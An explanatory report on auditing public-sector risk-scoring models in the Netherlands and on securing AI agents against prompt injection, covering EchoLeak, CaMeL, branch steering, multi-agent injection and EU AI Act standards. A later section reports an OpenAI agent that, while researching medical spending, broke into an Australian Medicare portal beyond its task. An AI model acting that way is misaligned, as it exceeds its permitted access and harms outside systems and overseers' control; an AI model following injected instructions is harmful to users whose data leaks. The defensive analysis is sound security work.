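The Netherlands Court of Audit later surveyed 70 government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) and counted 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, 167 of them experimental. The organisations had not weighed risks against benefits for more than half of the systems, and had listed only 5% of the systems in the public Algorithm Register. The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

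The court examines three algorithms in depth each year, according to a ministerial letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate it would need 144 years to examine 433 systems. Its recent choices include a scan that the employee insurance agency uses to find people who may be to blame for losing their jobs, and a customs algorithm for checking exports, which the court said needed improvement. For most systems, any audit will therefore have to come from the organisation that uses them or from someone it hires.

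### Why officials want risk scores

Officials use these tools mainly because they have more cases than their staff can check. Under the Covid support scheme, the algorithm approved applications it rated low risk, and the money arrived within five days. It could not reject anyone. Officials reviewed the remaining applications, with a note from the algorithm about what to look at. From 2013 to 2020, the benefits department had used an earlier risk model that sent staff as many of the riskiest applications as they had time to check. The court noted that checking without the model takes more people.

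Another argument is that officials discriminate too. The Algemene Rekenkamer cites an investigation by the accountancy firm PwC that found messages in which tax staff judged fraud risk by nationality and appearance. The court considers algorithmic decisions more transparent in principle than human ones. An algorithm leaves a rule that someone can examine, but only if the organisation keeps the rule and shows it to them. A biased rule can also do more damage than a biased official, because it applies to every case.

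### What journalists found in Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam began using a machine-learning model to select welfare recipients for investigation in 2017. From 2018 the city investigated thousands of people with high scores, and hundreds lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The city paused the model in 2021. Outside auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results, according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

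Those auditors identified a risk of bias, but measuring the bias required running the model. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries for the code, model files and training data of similar systems. Only Rotterdam handed over its model file, after a year of negotiation. Officials accidentally included the training data in the source code of some charts they sent, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). Lighthouse then worked with WIRED to reconstruct the system.

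The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including their relationships, languages and mental health history. *Rotterdam Risk Scores* explains that the model was built from gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to a person's data, then slightly raises or lowers a running total. Training builds the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The final total becomes a risk score, and the city investigated the people with the highest scores.

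Because the journalists had the model file, they could change one fact about a person, keep everything else the same and see how the score changed. They found that being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised the score. Language skill can be a proxy for ethnicity, so a model can discriminate by ethnicity without having it as an input.

A toy model shows why such a test must include many different people. Suppose the total starts at −1, having children adds 0.6 for people under 30 and 0.1 for everyone else, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). A childless person scores 0.27 at any age. A 25-year-old with children scores 0.40, and a 45-year-old with children scores 0.29. An auditor who tested only 45-year-olds would conclude that having children barely affects the score.

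The method also has limits that testing more cases does not remove. Changing one input can produce impossible profiles, such as a childless person with two dependent children. It can also understate the difference in scores between groups. If migrants are more likely to live in certain districts and the model also uses district, changing only a person's language leaves the disadvantage linked to district in place. An auditor therefore also has to compare the scores of real people in different groups, which requires data about those people.

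The training data can show where a bias came from. The court gives the example of an office that used to pursue one group of offenders, people who secretly lived with a partner, more intensively than others. If 5% of women and 5% of men break the rules, and the office investigates 400 of 1,000 women but only 100 of 1,000 men, it will catch 20 women and 5 men. A model trained on data that labels everyone else as honest will rate women as four times as risky, and the office will then investigate more women.

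Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias either.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam did test for bias. It spent years developing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for closer investigation. Lighthouse published an analysis of the model in 2025 with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

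The city used only 15 characteristics and left out obvious sources of discrimination such as gender and nationality. It chose a type of model that people can read and hired outside consultants. It also sought advice from a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. Investigators, not the model, would decide whether an applicant had done anything wrong.

The main measure of bias was the difference between groups in how often the model flagged people who had done nothing wrong. The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality or a migration background more often than others, although nationality was not an input. The developers then reweighted the training data, changing how much past cases from different groups counted. In tests on past cases, this removed most of the difference.

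In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on new applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project.

Reweighting had balanced the errors on old cases, but this did not guarantee the same balance among new applicants. Amsterdam found this out because it had decided beforehand what to measure and ran a limited pilot, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for years without measuring the same thing. Critics can fairly object that Amsterdam still experimented on people who depended on welfare, after their representatives had told it not to.

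### What an audit needs

The Dutch cases suggest what an organisation has to provide before anyone can audit its system:

- **Criteria.** Amsterdam could recognise failure because it had defined wrongful flagging and compared it across groups.
- **Access.** The passport agency could not check software that its supplier controlled.
- **Saved versions of the model and data.** An auditor who receives today's model cannot explain a score from three years ago.
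- **Decision logs.** These link each person's data, the model version and the score to what an official then did.
- **Independence.** The auditor must be able to publish an unwelcome result.

Aircraft certification has much the same requirements. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes them as independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the faults they are meant to find. For example, finding a fault in how two systems interact requires testing both together.

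What an auditor can find out depends on the kind of access they have. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri et al., 2026) distinguishes the three levels in the table.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can answer for a welfare score | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Do two people who differ in one respect get different scores? | Whether people with high scores really broke the rules |
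| White-box | The model's internal workings as well | Which inputs matter, and how do they combine? | Whether the training data were skewed |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documents and internal test results | How did the city define fraud, and whom had it investigated before? | Whether the files match the system in use |

Interviews with staff provide information that files rarely contain, such as whether caseworkers ever disagree with a high score. Someone who sees only the scores the city has already issued, and cannot submit test cases, has less than black-box access. They could compare average scores between groups such as men and women, but would struggle to tell whether gender or something associated with it caused the difference.

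Not everyone needs the highest level. Research that the court cites found that Dutch citizens mainly want to know about privacy, human control and why the government uses the algorithm, and care relatively little about technical details.

### Looking for failures before release

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) proposes a way for companies to audit their own systems before release. Internal auditors define the scope, map the people and processes involved, collect documents, test the system, and weigh the results against the organisation's principles. They keep the evidence in a design history file, as makers of medical devices do. Internal auditors have full access and can stop a bad system before it affects anyone. But they work for the company that wants to release it, so Raji and colleagues present the method as a complement to external audits.

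Part of the method is failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have used since the 1940s. They list the ways in which each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They then often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first. Here is how that might look for a welfare system, with invented ratings:

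| Failure | Effect | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The software still uses last year's income limit | Eligible people lose money | 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 |
| Some records disappear during a data transfer | Some applicants get no decision | 6 × 3 × 5 = 90 |
| Past investigations targeted one group | The model keeps targeting that group | 8 × 6 × 8 = 384 |

The court's questions cover all of these failures. The court found that organisations often took the absence of error messages as proof that they had processed every record, which would make the second failure harder to notice. The skewed data rank first largely because they cause no visible malfunction.

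The products are only a rough guide, since a score of 384 does not mean nine times the danger of a score of 42. The method also considers failures one by one, so it can miss accidents in which every part works as intended, like the one at Leveson's chemical reactor.

### Investigating after something goes wrong

Dutch probation officers use a formula called OxRec about 44,000 times a year (NL Times, 2026) to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. In February 2026, government inspectors reported errors in it. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), the most serious was that it underestimated the risk of reoffending. An official said she could not rule out that the system had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

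Accident investigators would want a count instead of "very unlikely". If the service had kept each offender's data, the version of the formula and the advice that followed, it could recalculate every score with the corrected formula and list the cases in which the risk category changed. Someone could then read those files. Without such records, nobody can identify the people affected, and correcting the formula helps only future offenders. The law may require an organisation to keep logs, but the logs must contain this information for the recalculation to be possible.

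Developers seldom log what an auditor would need to investigate bias. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 public software projects that used tools for privacy, fairness, explanation or security. Of 5,733 calls to these tools, 89.3% concerned privacy and only 2.1% fairness. The developers logged ordinary performance figures but not measures of fairness between groups. Call counts measure effort crudely, because one project can make thousands of calls, and public code may differ from what governments run. The lack of fairness measures in the logs matters more, because a later auditor has to reconstruct them from raw data, if those still exist.

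### Audits that stop at the model

Rotterdam's model selected people for investigation, but investigators and officials made any decision to end their benefits, so an audit of the scores alone would miss part of the harm. In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) interviewed people who build and run models in the financial industry. They similarly found that the standard development process covered data, software and technical measures, but largely left out the people who use the outputs and the rules they work under.

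Research on auditing has a similar gap. Davis and colleagues searched 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine how a system's parts interact with each other or with their surroundings, and found only 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. They also cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI assess the model and only 3% assess the full system. Their search ended in 2024, so it misses newer work.

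A wider audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer's 2026 *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, examined iTrechter, a Dutch police system that searches data from sensors, such as cameras that read number plates, for patterns that might indicate a crime. Officers then decide which matches to follow up. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and none may run for more than a year.

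The police did not track how many matches officers followed up, or how many of those led to anything. Even a complete copy of the software would not have provided these figures. Without them, nobody can weigh the benefits of the system against the harm to drivers whom the police stop for no good reason.

### Whether audits change anything

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits can become rituals, in which organisations learn to produce what auditors check without improving their work. The Nimrod's safety case was such a ritual. Dutch experience offers some support for Power's concern. In 2022 the court criticised the police for not carrying out a privacy assessment for their crime-forecasting system, and in 2026 it found that they had not done one for iTrechter either, although the law required it.

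Another audit led Rotterdam to pause its model. The police have also stopped using the crime-forecasting system, NL Times reported in February 2026, though the court's criticism four years earlier may not have been the reason. The iTrechter audit also gave credit for safeguards that worked without the required paperwork, such as the prosecutor's approval, which a purely ritual audit would have ignored.

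Audits are more likely to have an effect if someone can act on their findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit can publish its findings and inform parliament, but ministers were responsible for making the police and the migration service respond. Audits would have more force if systems had to pass them before use, as aircraft must be certified before they fly. However, this would also give organisations a stronger reason to describe their systems as low risk to avoid the audit.

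### Privacy, secrecy and zero-knowledge proofs

Auditors need sensitive information to test for bias, but privacy law requires organisations to collect as little of it as possible. In its 2022 audit, for example, the court faulted the police both for collecting nationality data that their calculations did not use and for not checking whether the results were biased. One way to meet both demands would be to let a separate body hold the sensitive data and use them only for testing.

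A supplier may also want to keep its model secret to protect its product, and a welfare office may fear that people will learn which answers avoid an investigation. Giving an auditor confidential access addresses both concerns, but the public then has to trust the auditor.

Zero-knowledge proofs reduce the need for that trust. They let one party prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data in it. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply them to a bank that wants to keep its credit-scoring model secret. The bank first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved model, which changes if anyone alters the model. When it calculates a score, it also produces a proof that there is a secret *w*, the model's parameters, for which

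*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

where *C* is the calculation, *x* the public input and *y* the score. The auditor can check the proof and the fingerprint without seeing *w*. If the input is private, the bank can instead prove that it belongs to an approved set.

Producing a proof for a small neural network with 7,800 parameters took about 0.74 seconds on a workstation, and checking it took 0.15 seconds. Proofs for image models with up to 3.5 million parameters took just under eight seconds. Producing a proof is far slower than running the model, but fast enough for an auditor to check a sample of decisions. The proof applies to a version of the model with rounded numbers, so a score very close to the threshold for investigation could fall on the wrong side.

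A valid proof shows that the approved model produced the score, but it does not show that the model should have been approved. Rotterdam could have proved that it calculated all its scores correctly even though they were biased. Researchers have also designed proofs for measures of fairness, but someone still has to choose the measure and check that the underlying data are sound.

An organisation could also prove things about the approved model while using a different one on the public. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. They suggest having secure hardware confirm which model is running, or linking every input and output to the model's fingerprint in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

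## Securing AI agents that read untrusted text

The Dutch auditors mostly looked for unintended mistakes, but an AI agent that handles someone's email also has to withstand deliberate misuse. Such an agent combines a language model, which generates text in response to text, with tools for tasks such as searching files and sending messages. Anyone who emails the user can include instructions in the message, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

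### One channel for instructions and data

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes the problem to the way software feeds text to language models. The software joins the user's request and the contents of an email into one sequence. No known method reliably makes a model follow the instructions in one part of the sequence while treating the rest as data.

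Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a website executes a visitor's form input as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and values to the database separately, but a language model receives instructions and data in the same input. To steal information, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted text, can access private data and can communicate with the outside world, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

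Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, had all three. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data by emailing an employee, who did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about their work, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and leak information from those documents. The attack, which Aim called EchoLeak, got past all the safeguards Microsoft had installed, including a classifier that looked for injected instructions and a filter on Copilot's answers.

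Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral recommend least privilege, among other measures, but trimming Copilot's permissions would have helped only partly because it needed access to both emails and files. The danger came from letting an outsider's email influence what happened to the files.

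### Why a good filter can still fail

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) sorts defences by where they act. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages, or filter or mark untrusted text before the model reads it. They can also build the surrounding software to limit the harm the model can do if an injection succeeds.

Training has made models much more resistant to known attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models. With no other defence, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, an older model, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. If the attacks were a random sample, the zero-failure bound from road testing would put GPT-5.5's failure rate below about 0.3%. But attackers look for inputs that the testers did not try. In a large exercise the researchers cite, attackers adapted to each model and had some success against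 every leading model tested.

Filters have the same weakness. If a filter blocks 99% of attacks and an attacker tries 500 variants, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The attacker can then reuse that variant against everyone who relies on the same filter. This is why Willison considers 99% "a failing grade" in application security.

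The alternative is to give up some of the agent's flexibility. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes work by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere on agents designed so that they cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. CaMeL is the most studied system of this kind.

### One email task through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presented CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). CaMeL builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the work between two language models. A planner receives the user's request and chooses what to do without ever seeing untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

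Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. An attacker wrote that email and hid an instruction in it to forward the whole inbox.

1. The planner turns the request into a short program. It will fetch the email, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address and send the reminder there. Since the planner has not seen the email, the hidden instruction cannot add a step that forwards the inbox.
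2. An interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email and passes it to the quarantined model. This model may return only an email address. The attacker can still trick it into returning the wrong one.
3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the email, so it is untrusted. The wording of the reminder came from the planner, so it is trusted.
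4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the address is not on the user's list, the user has to approve it.

With the two models alone, the reminder would have gone to the attacker. Had the user asked the agent to send Bob a confidential document, the attacker would have received that instead. The labels prevent this because they follow the data through every calculation. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, rank labels from most to least trusted and give each new value the least trusted label among its inputs:

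label(*f*(*a*, *b*)) = max(label(*a*), label(*b*)),

where a higher label means less trust. Pasting an untrusted address into a trusted sentence therefore makes the whole sentence untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the resulting guarantee formally: changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that passes a test for trust.

Like the run-time monitor for collision avoidance, CaMeL does not rely on the learned model resisting every bad input. Its guarantee still holds if the model is replaced, as long as the interpreter works and the policies are right.

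### Fewer finished tasks and more questions for the user

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as office work, banking and travel, along with attacks on them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), compared with 59 (61%) for SecureClaw.

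The setup could explain part of this gap. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any output, so it needs a description of the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. They also found that, on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

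CaMeL also takes a lot of computation to run. For the median task, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured about 2.8 times as much text going into the models and 2.7 times as much coming out as with no defence. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

Someone must also write and maintain the policies, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools. If the policies are too cautious, the agent will keep asking for permission, and users will start approving everything without reading it. Tallam and Miller therefore suggest three tiers. The agent could read low-risk data after a basic check, would ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and would need strong approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. This resembles an integrity level, because the strictness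 depends on what could go wrong. Al-Refai and colleagues propose certifying whole agents on the same principle, with graded levels like those used for aviation and cars.

### Attacks that leave the plan alone

CaMeL protects an agent's actions more than its text output. If a user asks for a summary of a document, an attacker's text can still end up in the summary and mislead the reader. Tallam and Miller also warn about side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly. For example, if a secret number determines how many times a program repeats a web request, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

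Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. They normally choose each step after looking at the screen, whereas CaMeL's planner has to plan for every situation in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) made this work by having the planner write many alternative branches. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected leading models.

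An attacker can exploit any of these branches. For example, a plan might include a step for closing a cookie notice if one appears. If a malicious advertisement imitates a cookie notice, the agent follows its approved plan to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A later paper, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), describes a defence that limits the websites and tools each branch may use, and asks the user for critical values that no authorised source can supply.

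CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it may detect a forbidden step only after doing most of the work, and it cannot easily express a rule about the whole task. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, addresses these problems by converting the plan into a diagram of its possible states and using a model checker, a program that searches every path for a violation. A rule might forbid the agent to disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the planner tries to repair the plan. As with the collision-avoidance networks, a proof covers only the rules that someone thought to write.

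Agents that are each secure alone can also be insecure when combined. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three agents, all running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator divided the work between them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database, which never reached the planners of the first agent or the orchestrator. But the orchestrator put the summary, which carried the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent sent the data to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

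The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Moving from CaMeL on each agent to multi-CaMeL reduced task completion on the professional benchmark by only about three percentage points. These tests switched off CaMeL's policies on where data may go, so they measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan.

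### Fault trees and attack trees

Safety engineers can often estimate failure rates, as Waymo does for crashes. An attacker deliberately picks the worst input and tries again if the attack fails, so a failure rate from ordinary use is weak evidence of how secure a system is. Safety and security engineers use diagrams that reflect this difference.

Engineers at Bell Labs developed fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts an accident at the top and works down to the failures that could cause it. Attack trees, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, look similar but have an attacker's goal at the top.

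| | Fault tree | Attack tree |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | Failures with estimated probabilities | Steps with estimated costs |
| Either branch is enough | Small probabilities roughly add up | The attacker takes the cheaper branch |
| Both branches are necessary | Probabilities multiply, if failures are independent | Costs add up |

Suppose two filters protect an agent, and each independently misses a random 1% of malicious emails. A fault tree gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both miss the same email. Now suppose an attacker needs two days to find a way past the first filter and three days for the second. In an attack tree, the break-in takes five days of work, after which the same email may succeed every time. The EchoLeak attack got past Copilot's safeguards in roughly this way, by exploiting a weakness in each.

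The attacker could also steal a password, which would take ten days. The whole attack then takes min(2 + 3, 10) = 5 days. Adding a third filter that takes 20 days to defeat raises the time only to ten days, because the attacker will switch to stealing the password. An attack tree can therefore show where further protection would be wasted. Its time estimates are mostly guesses, however, and they can drop suddenly if someone publishes a working method.

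### Starting from the loss

Analysts can combine the two approaches by asking whether someone could cause each hazard deliberately. SMIRK's safety case left this question out, so it covered a cone that the camera mistakes for a person, but not an image designed to fool the camera.

In 2013, William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed STPA-Sec, a systematic version of this security-informed hazard analysis. It extends Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. For example, a clinic might have an agent that reads incoming email and sends patients their test results.

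The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a stranger learning someone's diagnosis or a patient missing an urgent result. They then draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. The agent might send a result to the wrong person, fail to send an urgent result, send a result before a doctor has approved it, or stop sending after the first page.

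Finally, they look for both accidental and deliberate causes. A result could go to the wrong person because two patients share a name or because an injected instruction changed the address. Checking the address against the patient's record would prevent both errors, and the clinic would not need to predict how an attacker might word the instruction.

STPA-Sec does not estimate how likely an attack is, so a clinic with a limited budget still has to decide which scenarios to address first. Analysts also need to know about prompt injection to recognise it as a cause. Attack trees can supply some of that detail once analysts have used STPA-Sec to identify the commands worth protecting.

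### A patch that has to wait for a safety test

Safety and security can also conflict. Suppose the supplier of the clinic's agent discovers an injection flaw and has a patch ready in two days, but the clinic's safety procedure requires six weeks of tests to confirm that any new version still sends urgent results to the right patients. The clinic can install the patch at once and risk a new fault that delays a result, or it can finish the tests first and leave the flaw open to attack for those six weeks.

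The risks are difficult to compare. If the chance of an attack is 2% each week, it is about 11% over six weeks, against perhaps a 1% chance that the patch contains a dangerous fault. But nobody has a good basis for the 2%, and it could rise sharply on the day the supplier announces the patch. The harms are also different in kind, and it is hard to weigh a leaked diagnosis against a missed one.

The clinic can largely avoid the dilemma by removing the agent's permission to send messages while the clinic tests the patch. If enough staff are available, they can send the results themselves, which is slower but keeps both risks low. The clinic could also agree in advance on a shorter set of tests for urgent patches, much as the FDA authorises some changes to medical devices before manufacturers make them. Security fixes can be slow even without recertification. Microsoft, for example, took about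 four months to fix EchoLeak.

### What the European standard asks for

The European standards body ETSI adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Article 15 of the EU AI Act separately requires cybersecurity for high-risk systems.

The standard limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function, and requires an assessment of the risks they pose. This is least privilege, although the standard uses that phrase only for the separate environments in which developers build and adjust models.

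Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. ETSI requires such layers, though it does not use the term. Developers have to design systems to withstand attacks, clean their input data and limit how often outsiders can query a model. Operators have to log what the system and its users do, and prepare for incidents and recovery. EchoLeak showed that one attacker can defeat several layers in turn, so counting layers is not enough to judge how secure a system is. Layers help more if they work in different ways, such as a filter that looks for suspicious wording and a policy that blocks unknown recipients whatever the wording.

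Few organisations train their own models, and the supply-chain rules reflect this. Anyone who uses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards. Developers and operators must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. Developers also have to publish cryptographic fingerprints of the model components they release. A matching fingerprint proves that the customer has the file the developer released, but the file could still contain a flaw from poisoned training data. ETSI expects people to discover such poisoning late, if at all, so developers must record where public training data came from.

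ETSI requires developers to supply security updates where possible, and to have contingency plans for when they cannot. It also recommends testing a major update as if it were a new model. The clinic would have to decide whether patching or testing comes first. Much of the standard consists of similar duties without thresholds. The standard also acknowledges that AI systems will remain riskier than other software even with all the controls in place.

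### When the agent is the intruder

All these defences assume that the attacker is outside the system. But in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while working on a legitimate task, researching medical spending. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

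The portal's weakness resembled the one behind prompt injection. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface. Without needing a password, the model read parts of the server's program files and created a small test file. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that OpenAI later named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed.

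Separating the user's request from untrusted text would not have prevented this, because the agent was pursuing its operator's own request. The operator has to limit what the agent can do even when nobody is attacking it. A list of permitted websites might not have been enough either, since the agent needed public spending figures and got in through a public interface. A stricter design would have let the agent download published pages through an intermediary and blocked all other requests, but the agent would then have been unable to use interactive reports, which some research needs.

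OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the breach as happening during internal training and evaluation, so ETSI's rule on separate development environments applies. The standard justifies that separation mainly by the need to protect training data, but if an agent can hack, the separation also has to protect the outside world from the agent.

Monitoring came too late to stop the breach, which took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an inbox for tips from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced measures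 to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

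## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

The EU AI Act requires providers of the systems it classes as high-risk to build in safeguards before they sell a system or put it into use, whereas OpenAI introduced its new measures after its agent had broken into a public website. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, bank or hospital, is the deployer.

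A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, decisions about welfare benefits and parts of policing. Annex I lists European product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. A learned model in one of these products is high-risk if the product's safety depends on it and the product must undergo an outside assessment.

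The Act leaves cars and aircraft under their own safety laws, which are supposed to adopt its requirements over time. It would therefore not directly govern a car's automatic braking for pedestrians or a drone's collision-avoidance network.

### Four properties as design duties

Articles 9 to 15 set out the design requirements for high-risk systems. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must then remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Safety engineering follows the same order, with inherently safe design before procedural safeguards. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds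 chosen beforehand. Article 9 doesn't set an acceptable level of remaining risk, so the provider has to judge what is acceptable.

Articles 12 to 15 correspond fairly closely to the four properties.

| Article | Property | What the system needs | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Auditability | Automatic logs throughout its life | Which events to log, for most systems |
| 13 | Transparency | Instructions that let deployers interpret and use its output properly | How much explanation is enough |
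| 14 | Controllability | A design that lets people understand, override and stop it | How often they must succeed |
| 15 | Security | Resistance to outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance | What level of resistance is "appropriate" |

The instructions under Article 13 must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, when it may become dangerous and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. Their contents are similar to those of the model cards that American health-software suppliers will soon no longer have to provide. The instructions are for the deployer, such as an employer. A rejected job applicant has narrower rights under other articles to learn that the employer used a high-risk system and to ask what part it played in the decision.

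Article 14 is more specific about what supervisors must be able to do than about what results they must achieve. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

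Article 15 also covers accuracy and robustness. Its security provisions list several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. A 2026 amendment makes explicit that a product also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting that law's conditions.

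### The presumption of conformity

Words such as "appropriate" are hard to design to, so the EU relies on technical standards to provide the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, reviews the results and publishes references in the EU's Official Journal to the ones it accepts, which then count as harmonised standards. Companies don't have to use a harmonised standard, but a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that public authorities then have to disprove conformity.

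This presumption matters a great deal because many providers assess their own systems.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit or welfare system | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise an outside assessor | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical device with a high-risk learned component | The outside assessor that device law requires | 2 August 2028 |
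| Car or aircraft | The authorities under vehicle or aviation law | When those laws adopt the requirements |

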